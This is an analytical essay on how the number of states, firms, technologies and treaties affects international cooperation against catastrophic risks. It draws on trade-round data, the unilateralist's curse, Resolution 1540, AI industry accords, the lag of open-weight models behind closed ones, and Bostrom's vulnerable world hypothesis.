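The economist Mancur Olson is the usual source for the view that small groups cooperate more easily, but his book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) also contains an exception. In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough from a common good to pay for all of it alone. If one state would get a benefit of 3 from an action that costs it 2.5, it will act regardless of how many other states do nothing. This is encouraging for tasks that one rich country can perform, such as cataloguing asteroids. It helps less with limits on a technology, because one state cannot exercise restraint on another's behalf. It can only pay or pressure the other state to hold back.

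The political scientist Miles Kahler argued in a 1992 article that institutions with large memberships had worked better than theory predicted, partly because a few major powers did much of the bargaining inside them. Gilligan uses Kahler's account of the postwar "impulse toward universality" to question the idea that broad agreements must be weak. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, began with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies of the time. The International Monetary Fund began with 39, about 89%. The founders of both institutions did not keep membership small to exclude less cooperative states.

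The conflict between breadth and depth that Gilligan disputes comes from a model in which all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven join and vote, the rule matches the sixth state's preference. If only the first five join, it matches the third state's preference and is stricter. Gilligan shows that the conflict disappears in a broad class of cases if each member may accept a different limit. Adding a reluctant state then brings some extra restraint without relaxing anyone else's obligations.

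His argument is persuasive for quotas on emissions or stockpiles, which can differ between countries. It is less useful for a complete ban, because a ban sets the same limit, zero, for every member. If a government will not accept zero, the others must either leave it out or weaken the ban.

When there are more states, governments may also worry less about who gains most. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an introduction to international relations theory, explains that realists expect governments to ask whether a deal helps a partner more than it helps them. Suppose a deal gives state A a gain of 3 and state B a gain of 5. If they are the only two states and A cares only about its relative position, A refuses because it would fall behind by 2. If there are eight other states that gain nothing, A's nine rivals gain about 0.56 on average, so A gains about 2.4 relative to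 them. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued more generally in 1991 that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation much more between two states than among many.

The calculation assumes that A worries about all nine rivals equally. If A fears only B, the result is the same as if they were the only two states. Snidal's argument is therefore most reassuring when there are many comparable powers, and much less so when two rivals dominate a technology and worry mainly about each other.

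Governments can also change the form of an agreement to suit its size. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) conjectures that as membership grows, states will centralise the work, accept less individual control and adopt less flexible rules. Centralisation simplifies communication. If 44 states exchange information in pairs, they need 946 channels, but if each reports to a central secretariat, they need only 44. Less flexible rules would be more troubling for a technology that is still developing. Each revision requires negotiating with every government again, so a large group has a reason to avoid revisions, and its rules are more likely to become locked in.

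### Whose effort decides the outcome

The self-enforcing agreement model adds up everyone's restraint, so that each contribution is worth the same. This is roughly right for greenhouse gases, but other dangers work differently. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the distinction in his 1983 article *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*.

Sometimes the least careful participant decides the outcome. A dangerous pathogen that escapes from just one laboratory can start a pandemic. Each additional state with such laboratories lowers the chance that all of them stay safe, just as each additional signatory lowers the chance of unanimity. But free riding is less of a problem here, because a state that neglects its own laboratories endangers its own people and cannot rely on other states' care to protect them. A state that falls short may lack money or skill, which richer members can supply.

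In other cases the outcome depends on the most successful participant. If one country develops a vaccine or deflects an asteroid, others may benefit without having contributed. If each country that tries has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two countries and 96% with nine. Having a larger number of capable states therefore helps, although each may be tempted to leave the expense to another, and several may pay to duplicate the same work.

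A single violator may be enough to defeat the purpose of a weapons ban, as with the careless laboratory. The violator may also gain from being the only state with the weapon, which gives it a reason to cheat that the careless laboratory's government lacks. Having more states involved is therefore most likely to be an obstacle when a single violation is dangerous and also benefits the violator.

### Evidence from the laboratory

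Economists have tested some of these ideas on volunteers. In the standard experiment, each person receives tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. A kept token pays its owner 1, while a contributed token pays everyone in the group a smaller amount, such as 0.3. At that rate, contributing a token loses the contributor 0.7 but raises the group's total payoff if the group has at least four members.

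In *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994), Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams compared contributions to a shared fund in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. When each contributed token returned 0.3 of its value to every member, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. Larger groups had more to gain, since a contributed token was worth 1.2 in total to a group of four and 30 to a group of 100. In 1988, Isaac and Walker had found with groups of 4 and 10 that contributions fell when the return to each person fell as the group grew, but they found no support for an effect of group size alone. These results are evidence against a general rule that larger groups free-ride more. But the participants gave money to a fund, whereas states that limit a weapon may expose themselves to attack.

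Experiments closer to treaty-making give more support to the economists' model, mainly to its prediction that strict agreements attract few members. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let players form coalitions under different rules. As the model predicts, few players joined when the rules required members to take full account of one another's benefits. Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, found that people contributed more when they could form a coalition. But coalitions were larger when the public good was worth more, whereas the model predicts smaller ones.

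### Evidence from negotiations

The available statistics on governments mostly measure how long talks last. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied the negotiation of 168 multilateral agreements and tested several possible influences on their length, including the number of parties and the intended duration of the agreement. Her main result is that when an intergovernmental organisation makes the first proposal, negotiations over security take longer, while those on other subjects are shorter. If this holds generally, having such an organisation propose first could speed up an environmental treaty but slow down an arms treaty.

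The clearest estimate of how the number of parties affects negotiating time comes from trade. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) collected start and end dates for the negotiations of 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of parties was −0.642, so doubling the number of parties lowers that rate by about 36%. If the rate stayed constant throughout the talks, they would last about 56% longer on average. Talks that spanned more than one region reached agreement at about half the rate of the others, while richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

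The estimated effect of the number of parties held up in most of Moser and Rose's checks. It shrank to −0.504 and lost statistical significance when they controlled for the participation of the European Union, the United States and existing trade blocs at the same time. These factors overlap with the number of parties, so the data may not separate their effects. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, another study of trade talks, likewise finds that two-party deals are quicker. It also finds that agreements with more provisions beyond ordinary tariff cuts take longer to negotiate and ratify.

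But these results provide little evidence about whether agreement becomes impossible, because Moser and Rose included only signed agreements, not negotiations that collapsed. Their evidence shows that successful talks among many states tend to be slow, but not how many talks fail or whether the extra time produces a better agreement. Trade is also a favourable subject for agreement, since members can usually withhold its benefits from outsiders, which they often cannot do with protection from a global catastrophe.

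Long negotiations may reflect how seriously governments take a deal. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to hold out for better terms. Bearce and colleagues (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, examined a random sample of agreements on various subjects. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. The finding supports Fearon's argument, although governments may also choose permanent terms for important subjects that would have taken longer anyway. Either way, a slow negotiation does not by itself show that too many parties are involved.

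### The trade rounds

The GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), are a rare case in which similar negotiations were repeated as membership grew. Moser and Rose give the number of participants in each round and its length, though the Doha round had not finished when they wrote.

| Round | Years | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
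| Torquay | 1950–51 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955–56 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960–62 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | from 2001 | 153 | more than 123 |

The table supports the claim that more participants make agreement harder, though not in every case. The first round cut 45,000 tariffs in six months, while the Doha round, with more than six times as many participants, was still going after ten years. But the length of the rounds did not grow with the number of participants quite as consistently as Moser and Rose write. Torquay had 38 participants and took seven months, while the later Dillon round had 26 and took 22 months.

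The subjects under negotiation also changed. Early rounds dealt mainly with tariffs, which governments could bargain over in pairs, product by product, before extending each cut to all members. The Tokyo round added codes on subsidies, technical standards and government purchasing. The Uruguay round added services and intellectual property, and created the WTO. These newer subjects reached further into domestic law than tariffs do. Because there have been only nine rounds, and membership and the agenda grew over the same decades, nobody can reliably say how much of the delay came from each.

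The two causes may also be connected. A larger membership has more varied interests, so negotiators add subjects until each government has something to gain, but the longer agenda also gives each government more to object to. The Doha round combined many subjects in a single package, which WTO members never completed. They did reach narrower agreements, on customs procedures in 2013 and fishing subsidies in 2022, even though the WTO had more members by then than when the round began.

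## What happens when firms, groups and individuals gain the capability

Companies, cults and lone biologists normally cannot sign a treaty, unlike the participants in the trade rounds, who could all sign what they had agreed. A treaty therefore reaches them mainly through the state where they operate, which has to pass a law, find the people who break it and punish them.

When firms, groups and individuals gain a capability, they make an agreement between governments less adequate, but they add no vetoes to the negotiations because their consent isn't needed. Suppose thirty governments have laboratories that can produce a certain pathogen, and all thirty ratify a ban. If the equipment later becomes cheap enough for ten thousand private laboratories, the treaty still has thirty parties, and each may be keeping its word, but the treaty's effect now depends on how well governments can monitor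 those laboratories. Rivals then have to judge whether a government can comply as well as whether it intends to. Governments may also become warier of signing, because inspectors who once needed access to a few military sites would now need access to private businesses.

Proposals for dealing with the spread of dangerous technology often have three stages. First, the major states agree among themselves while only they have the technology. They then negotiate non-proliferation agreements to keep it from spreading to other states. Finally, governments regulate the firms and individuals within their borders, and watch them if necessary.

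This plan requires finishing each step before the next set of actors gains the capability, which may leave little time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training an AI system to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. The plan also assumes that states get the technology first, but private firms built the leading AI systems. An agreement among the major states on AI would therefore depend from the start on regulating firms, which the plan leaves until last.

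### The chance that at least one actor misuses a technology

The earlier formula for independent risks, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n actors misuses a technology in a given year, where p is each actor's probability of misusing it. If p is 0.1%, this chance is about 1% for 10 actors, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. To keep the chance at 1% with 1,000 actors, governments would have to reduce p from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

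This calculation is weak in assuming a constant p, because later actors are unlikely to resemble the first ten. A state that considers using a weapon has to fear retaliation, while a cult that welcomes the end of the world does not. But most laboratory owners do not want to hurt anyone. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 actors would never misuse the technology and the other ten each have a 10% chance of doing so. The average is still 0.1%, and the total risk is about 65%, slightly higher than before. But the remedy is different, because the police need to find only the ten dangerous actors.

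Uncertainty about p lowers the total chance, as it does for risks that build up over centuries. If p is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% for everyone, the total chance for 1,000 actors falls to about 43%.

It is also easy to count too many actors. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that several people working together could cause a global catastrophe much more easily than one person could, and that in most cases all of them would need to share the motive. If so, n is closer to the number of groups that could form around such an aim than to the number of people with the right skills. The formula is a good reason to worry about the spread of a capability, but a forecast also requires an estimate of p for the actors about to acquire it.

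### Well-meaning actors who judge alone

Actors can also do great harm while trying to help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. The twentieth thinks the benefits are larger and goes ahead, which affects everyone. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for such projects to go ahead too often when each actor relies on its own judgement, because the most optimistic actor decides.

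In their model, no actor is selfish or biased. Each actor estimates a project's true value to the world with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly thinks the project is worthwhile if its error exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With p at 16%, the formula above gives about a 50% chance that somebody goes ahead if there are four actors, and a 97% chance if there are twenty.

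The result depends on the errors being independent. If all twenty governments relied on the same climate model and made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 16%. Independent judgement does harm here, although it usually helps a group because individual errors tend to cancel out in the average. The highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

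An actor that understands the problem can correct for it without consulting the others, by asking how reliable its own estimate would be if all of them had considered the same project and declined. In one version of the model, an actor should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 when one other actor could go ahead, and 1 when three others could. Actors that can communicate may do better by pooling their information or voting. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues point out that communication is sometimes impractical and that the actors may not be able to identify one another. Both difficulties are likely to get worse as a technology spreads beyond a small profession.

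The unilateralist's curse also applies when one actor can block something useful. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, the most pessimistic government determines whether it takes effect. Adding actors can therefore make harmful projects more likely to start and good treaties more likely to fail, even if everyone means well.

History offers mixed support for restraint. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, something many others could have done, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But Daniel Ellsberg also acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history might not have gone better if people had generally deferred to the group. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*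 reads this as conceding that the historical record does not support their principle.

They reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action too much for other reasons. A good record for dissent in politics and science is also weak evidence about whether one laboratory should release a self-spreading organism. The country could absorb the consequences if Ellsberg was wrong to release documents, but releasing the organism may leave no opportunity to correct a mistake.

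### Terrorists with large ambitions and small means

Some groups have wanted to destroy civilisation. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device to cause earthquakes, hoping to start an apocalyptic war. In its most notorious attack, on 20 March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. RISE, a radical environmental group, hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries.

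Kallenborn and Ackerman find that the ambition of such groups has vastly exceeded their capability. They conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, at least in the near to medium term. This is good evidence against treating every new dangerous technology as an imminent terrorist threat. It is less reassuring about the distant future, because some groups have wanted to do this much harm and lacked only the capability, which cheaper technology could give them.

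Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons terrorists could plausibly use for a direct attack on this scale, because a contagious organism copies and spreads itself. Terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear bombs, and would instead have to trick states into using theirs, for example by feeding an early-warning system false signs of a missile attack. Biology is also becoming easier to practise. By 2017 a team at the University of Alberta, with funding from the American company Tonix, had synthesised horsepox, a virus related to smallpox but harmless to humans.

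Experts disagree about how far this will go. Some think the threat is overblown because the technical obstacles are hard to overcome. In one study, the US National Academies described bottlenecks in modifying and creating pathogens, but accepted that most, if not all, could be overcome in time. Experts cannot settle the matter by studying past attacks, because nobody would survive a successful one to study it, and failed plots may differ from one that succeeds.

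Terrorists might also sabotage efforts to reduce a risk. If they got past security, they could disrupt an international summit with little more than explosives or small arms. But governments could usually meet again a few weeks later, so the attack would cause a delay rather than a lock-out. Sabotage would be far more serious if the world had only a few days to launch a mission against an approaching asteroid. An attack could also do lasting damage through the way governments respond. If terrorists killed many people with an engineered pathogen, governments might restrict biological research so severely that scientists were less prepared for a natural pandemic.

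### The duties of states under Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is the most direct attempt to make every government responsible for the non-state actors on its territory. It forbids states to support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against such attempts and against assisting or financing them. States must also account for and physically protect dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports.

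The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members without asking each to ratify. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that this was quicker than making a treaty in the usual way. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the five permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members. All fifteen members voted for the resolution on 28 April 2004, creating obligations for more than 190 governments.

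Enforcing the resolution remained a problem. It requires "appropriate effective" laws and controls but leaves much of their content to each government. It does not authorise the use of force, and Chatham House expected its effectiveness to depend largely on whether the monitoring committee and supportive states could get it implemented around the world. Some governments lack the lawyers, inspectors or money, so the resolution invites others to help them on request.

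The committee's mandate was originally for no more than two years, but the Council has renewed it several times, most recently until 2032. More than 180 governments have submitted at least one report, although it is much easier to show in a report that a law exists than that customs officers apply it. The absence of a catastrophic attack does not prove that the controls work either, because terrorists have had little capability anyway. Resolution 1540 is therefore strong evidence that a small group can impose a duty on all states, but much weaker evidence that states can carry it out.

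### Firms as opponents, parties and chokepoints

Unlike terrorists, firms have addresses, bank accounts and a lot to lose, so governments can regulate and bargain with them. But a firm that has invested heavily in a technology has a reason to oppose limits on it, as some chemical producers did early in the ozone talks. Firms may also support regulation for bad reasons. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

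Sometimes firms are parties to an arrangement. On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary and one page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models, during both training and use, for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an external auditor is to check them independently, and a board committee is to review the audits and ensure the company fixes any problems.

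The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to hold the first board reviews by then. These dates come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

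These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. They do not show how strict the auditor will be or what happens to a company that ignores the findings. The accord was reached quickly because only six companies and one government had to agree, and because the companies would supervise themselves. It is also domestic, so it gives other governments no assurance that their own firms or foreign rivals will accept the same limits.

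Governments have more power over a firm when others depend on what it makes. Ho and colleagues describe how the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used export controls to stop sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such controls can reach many users through a few suppliers. Controls on companies that synthesise DNA to order can do the same, since these companies can screen their customers and refuse dangerous sequences.

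A developer can be a chokepoint too. In June 2026, the US government effectively took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing export controls on them, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available again (Fortune, 2026). The government could do this because the models were closed, so customers used them through the developer and never received a copy.

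### How long a chokepoint lasts

Anyone can download the numerical parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. A government may be able to stop a developer from publishing new models, but it cannot recall every copy of those already published. The time between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability therefore roughly measures how long governments can keep a capability from everyone else by controlling a few firms.

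Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the leading models by an average of four months since January. It combined many tests into a single index of ability. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so there is no sign here that the lag is disappearing.

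The true lag between open and closed models may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. It also notes that leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

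Later estimates focus on cyberattack skills, where misuse is a more immediate concern. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the lag grew between July and October.

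Even a model that is half a year behind can be dangerous. Epoch AI reported later in October that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, did not sign the White House accord. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the US government's separate voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not yet cover open-source ones.

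Restrictions on the leading closed developers therefore seem to keep a dangerous capability from the public for only several months, unless developers of open-weight models also accept limits. That is enough time to repair many known software weaknesses but very little for diplomacy, since the regional trade agreements in Moser and Rose's data took 28 months on average to negotiate. Governments that start negotiating only after the capability appears in a closed model will probably still be negotiating when the public can download a model that has it. They could still agree to limit more powerful systems, but it would be too late to keep that capability within a few firms.

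## What happens when dangerous technologies multiply

The list of dangerous technologies is growing and now includes open-weight AI models. Each new technology raises the total risk and gives diplomats something else to negotiate, even if the number of capable states, firms and individuals stays the same. Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that the list may one day include a technology that governments in their current form could not contain.

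### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. They cannot put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

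Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example of a lucky draw. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In his scenario, the secret would have leaked or other physicists would have rediscovered it, and extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

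The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

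- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are involved.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

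Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- In Type 1, mass destruction becomes too easy. The homemade nuclear bomb is one example. Another is a pathogen that could kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year.
- In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, neither superpower could have counted on being able to retaliate, and each might have struck first out of fear.
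- In Type 2b, a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C. He suggests that a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's people into a harmful practice.
- In Type 0, a technology has a hidden danger. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere might have ended life on Earth.

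These vulnerabilities call for different agreements. A pact among a few powers could remove the temptation to strike first, but if mass destruction became easy, every government would have to control its own population. An agreement would do little about a hidden danger, since even well-coordinated governments would go ahead with a technology they believed was safe.

Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance would give general protection. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

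His argument about timing bears on lock-out. Governments might plan to cooperate once a black ball comes into view, but the time between seeing the danger and needing the agreement could be very short. It could even be negative if negotiators cannot explain the danger without spreading the knowledge of how to cause it. Talks can also go backwards, because a government that had agreed may change its mind while the others are still persuading a hold-out. He cites the nuclear powers, which accepted for decades that the danger was real but achieved only limited disarmament.

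### What the urn assumes about future inventions

The urn leads to a pessimistic conclusion partly because each draw is a surprise and the draws never stop. Suppose each major invention has an independent 1% chance of being a black ball. The chance of having drawn at least one is about 63% after 100 inventions and over 99% after 500. But if that 1% falls by 2% of its value with each invention, because better medicine, detectors and institutions make later discoveries less dangerous, the total chance never exceeds about 39%, however many inventions follow. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether protection improves fast enough, which we can't learn from the urn metaphor.

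Bostrom accepts that the urn image is too simple. Balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and some might be tied together, so that drawing one pulls out others. Ćirković goes further in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* and objects to treating invention as essentially random. Engineers build each technology from established or neighbouring ones, so he thinks researchers could map possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn.

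Such a map would be very useful to negotiators, who could start talks before anyone had a programme to defend. But it would probably be most reliable for technologies only a step or two away, which leave the least time to act. It could also guide people looking for a weapon. Bostrom illustrates this dilemma with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard could hardly persuade colleagues to keep quiet about it without telling them why it mattered.

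Ćirković also objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises many of the residual's members, so limiting totalitarian movements would shrink it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is not evidence of how often this happens.

Even a large reduction in the apocalyptic residual might help less than expected. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one member of this group or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten, halving the group's size moves it only a tenth to a twentieth of the way along that scale.

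### The arithmetic of separate treaties

A single "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is enough to make the vulnerable world hypothesis true, but reducing the risk from many less dangerous technologies can also require many treaties. Suppose ten technologies each carry a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1% a year. A treaty that halves the risk from one technology lowers the total only to about 0.95%, so halving the total would take ten such treaties, one for each technology.

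If each of ten negotiations has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But on average eight of the ten treaties succeed, and the expected yearly risk falls to about 0.6%, so most of the available benefit doesn't depend on all ten succeeding. The 11% matters most if a single unregulated technology would make catastrophe nearly certain, as a black ball would.

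The risks are also unlikely to be equal. If one technology accounts for 0.9% of the yearly risk and the other nine together account for 0.1%, a treaty that halves the largest risk lowers the total from 1% to about 0.55%. Governments that can identify the worst danger can therefore greatly reduce the total risk with one agreement.

Negotiations are not independent either, because the same governments conduct them. This correlation makes both complete success and widespread failure more likely. Suppose relations among the great powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and each treaty has a 98% chance of success when they are good and a 62% chance when they are bad. The average chance is still 80%, and the expected number of successes among ten treaties is still eight. But the chance that all ten succeed rises to about 41%, and the chance that at least half fail rises from about 3% to 16%.

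Negotiations can also compete with one another. If governments have enough experts to complete only eight of the ten treaties, the average success rate can still be 80%, but the chance of completing all ten is zero.

### Treaty congestion

Environmental law is a good place to look for such competition because its agreements multiplied quickly. *International Environmental Law* (Brown Weiss, 1993) reports fewer than three dozen multilateral environmental agreements in 1972 and nearly 900 legal instruments two decades later. These figures exaggerate the growth because the later count includes two-party agreements, non-binding documents and treaties on other subjects with some environmental provisions. *Treaty Congestion in International Environmental Law* (Hicks, 1999) gives a more comparable figure of 139 treaties in the UN's environmental register in 1989, about four times the number in 1972.

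From 1990 to 1992, governments held about a dozen important environmental negotiations at roughly the same time. If each met for four weeks a year, there would be 48 weeks of meetings a year. A large country can send a different team to each negotiation, but a small one with two or three specialists has to miss some meetings or follow the lead of a coalition. Negotiations on dangerous technologies may strain small delegations even more, because an expert on nerve agents can contribute little to talks about satellites.

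Lawyers call this strain *treaty congestion*, a term that also covers inconsistent obligations, duplicated administration and gaps that each treaty leaves for another to fill. Rabitz (2023) notes in *Technology and International Institutions* that an institution may need money for administration indefinitely, and that putting its rules into effect often requires expensive changes to national law. Each treaty may therefore leave a government with less capacity for the next.

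Brown Weiss also found no case in which states had weakened the provisions of an earlier environmental convention, and they had often strengthened or broadened them. This counts against the most pessimistic view, because at least until 1992, congestion had not led governments to weaken their existing agreements.

### Overlapping institutions

New technologies often fall partly under several existing bodies. A *regime complex* is a set of institutions that handle the same international issue, often without a clear division of labour. Rhodes and Kemp found one forming around AI. The International Telecommunication Union held AI summits, but its authority was limited to telecommunication systems, and attempts to expand its role in internet governance had met resistance. Autonomous weapons might come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding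 lasers. A committee on AI standards at another organisation had no mandate to deal with catastrophic uses.

Two competing texts covered cyberwarfare. Only NATO members had endorsed the Tallinn Manual, which offers non-binding advice on how international law applies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had a separate agreement among six members. When institutions overlap, a government that dislikes one set of rules can put its effort into another. But overlap also lets negotiators turn to another body when one is deadlocked. Overlap is most harmful when an adequate agreement has to include rivals who are each used to working through their own institution.

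### Fewer new treaties

*When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) contains the best-known measurement of treaty-making. It counts new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, excluding amendments, protocols and annexes to older ones. The count was between 34 and 37 in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, then fell to 20 in the 2000s. The paper reports none in 2011, 2012 or 2013, but the 2013 figure cannot cover the whole year, because states adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that April and the Minamata Convention on mercury in October.

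Other records also show a decline from the 1990s to the 2000s, though a smaller one:

| What the record counts | 1990s | 2000s | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New multilateral treaties deposited with the Secretary-General | 37 | 20 | −46% |
| The same, with amendments, protocols and annexes | 109 | 77 | −29% |
| Multilateral entries in the UN Treaty Series | 406 | 262 | −35% |
| Bilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series | 12,566 | 9,484 | −25% |

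These figures do not support the idea that agreement gets steadily harder as the number of states or treaties grows. UN membership rose from 60 in 1950 to 188 in 1999, while the number of new treaties per decade hardly changed. The number of treaties between two states fell by a quarter in the 2000s, which a larger number of parties cannot explain.

The counts are also a poor measure of restraint, since a minor technical convention counts as much as a ban on a weapon. The main count omits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention because states deposited them with governments instead of with the UN Secretary-General.

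Pauwelyn and colleagues suggest that existing treaties had already covered many subjects, and that governments increasingly preferred informal agreements. For example, the World Health Organization produced a binding convention on tobacco in 2003 but non-binding strategies on diet in 2004 and alcohol in 2010. *Treaty Stasis* (2017) argues that such a shift can be a sign that existing law works well. This is plausible for subjects with established rules, but much less plausible for a new, dangerous technology that no treaty covers.

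### Trading one issue for another

Having more issues to settle can also make agreement easier. Suppose a treaty on one technology would be worth 5 to state A and −2 to state B, while a treaty on another would be worth −2 to A and 5 to B. Each treaty fails alone because one state would lose from it. If the states adopt both, each gains 3. Scholars call this *issue linkage*.

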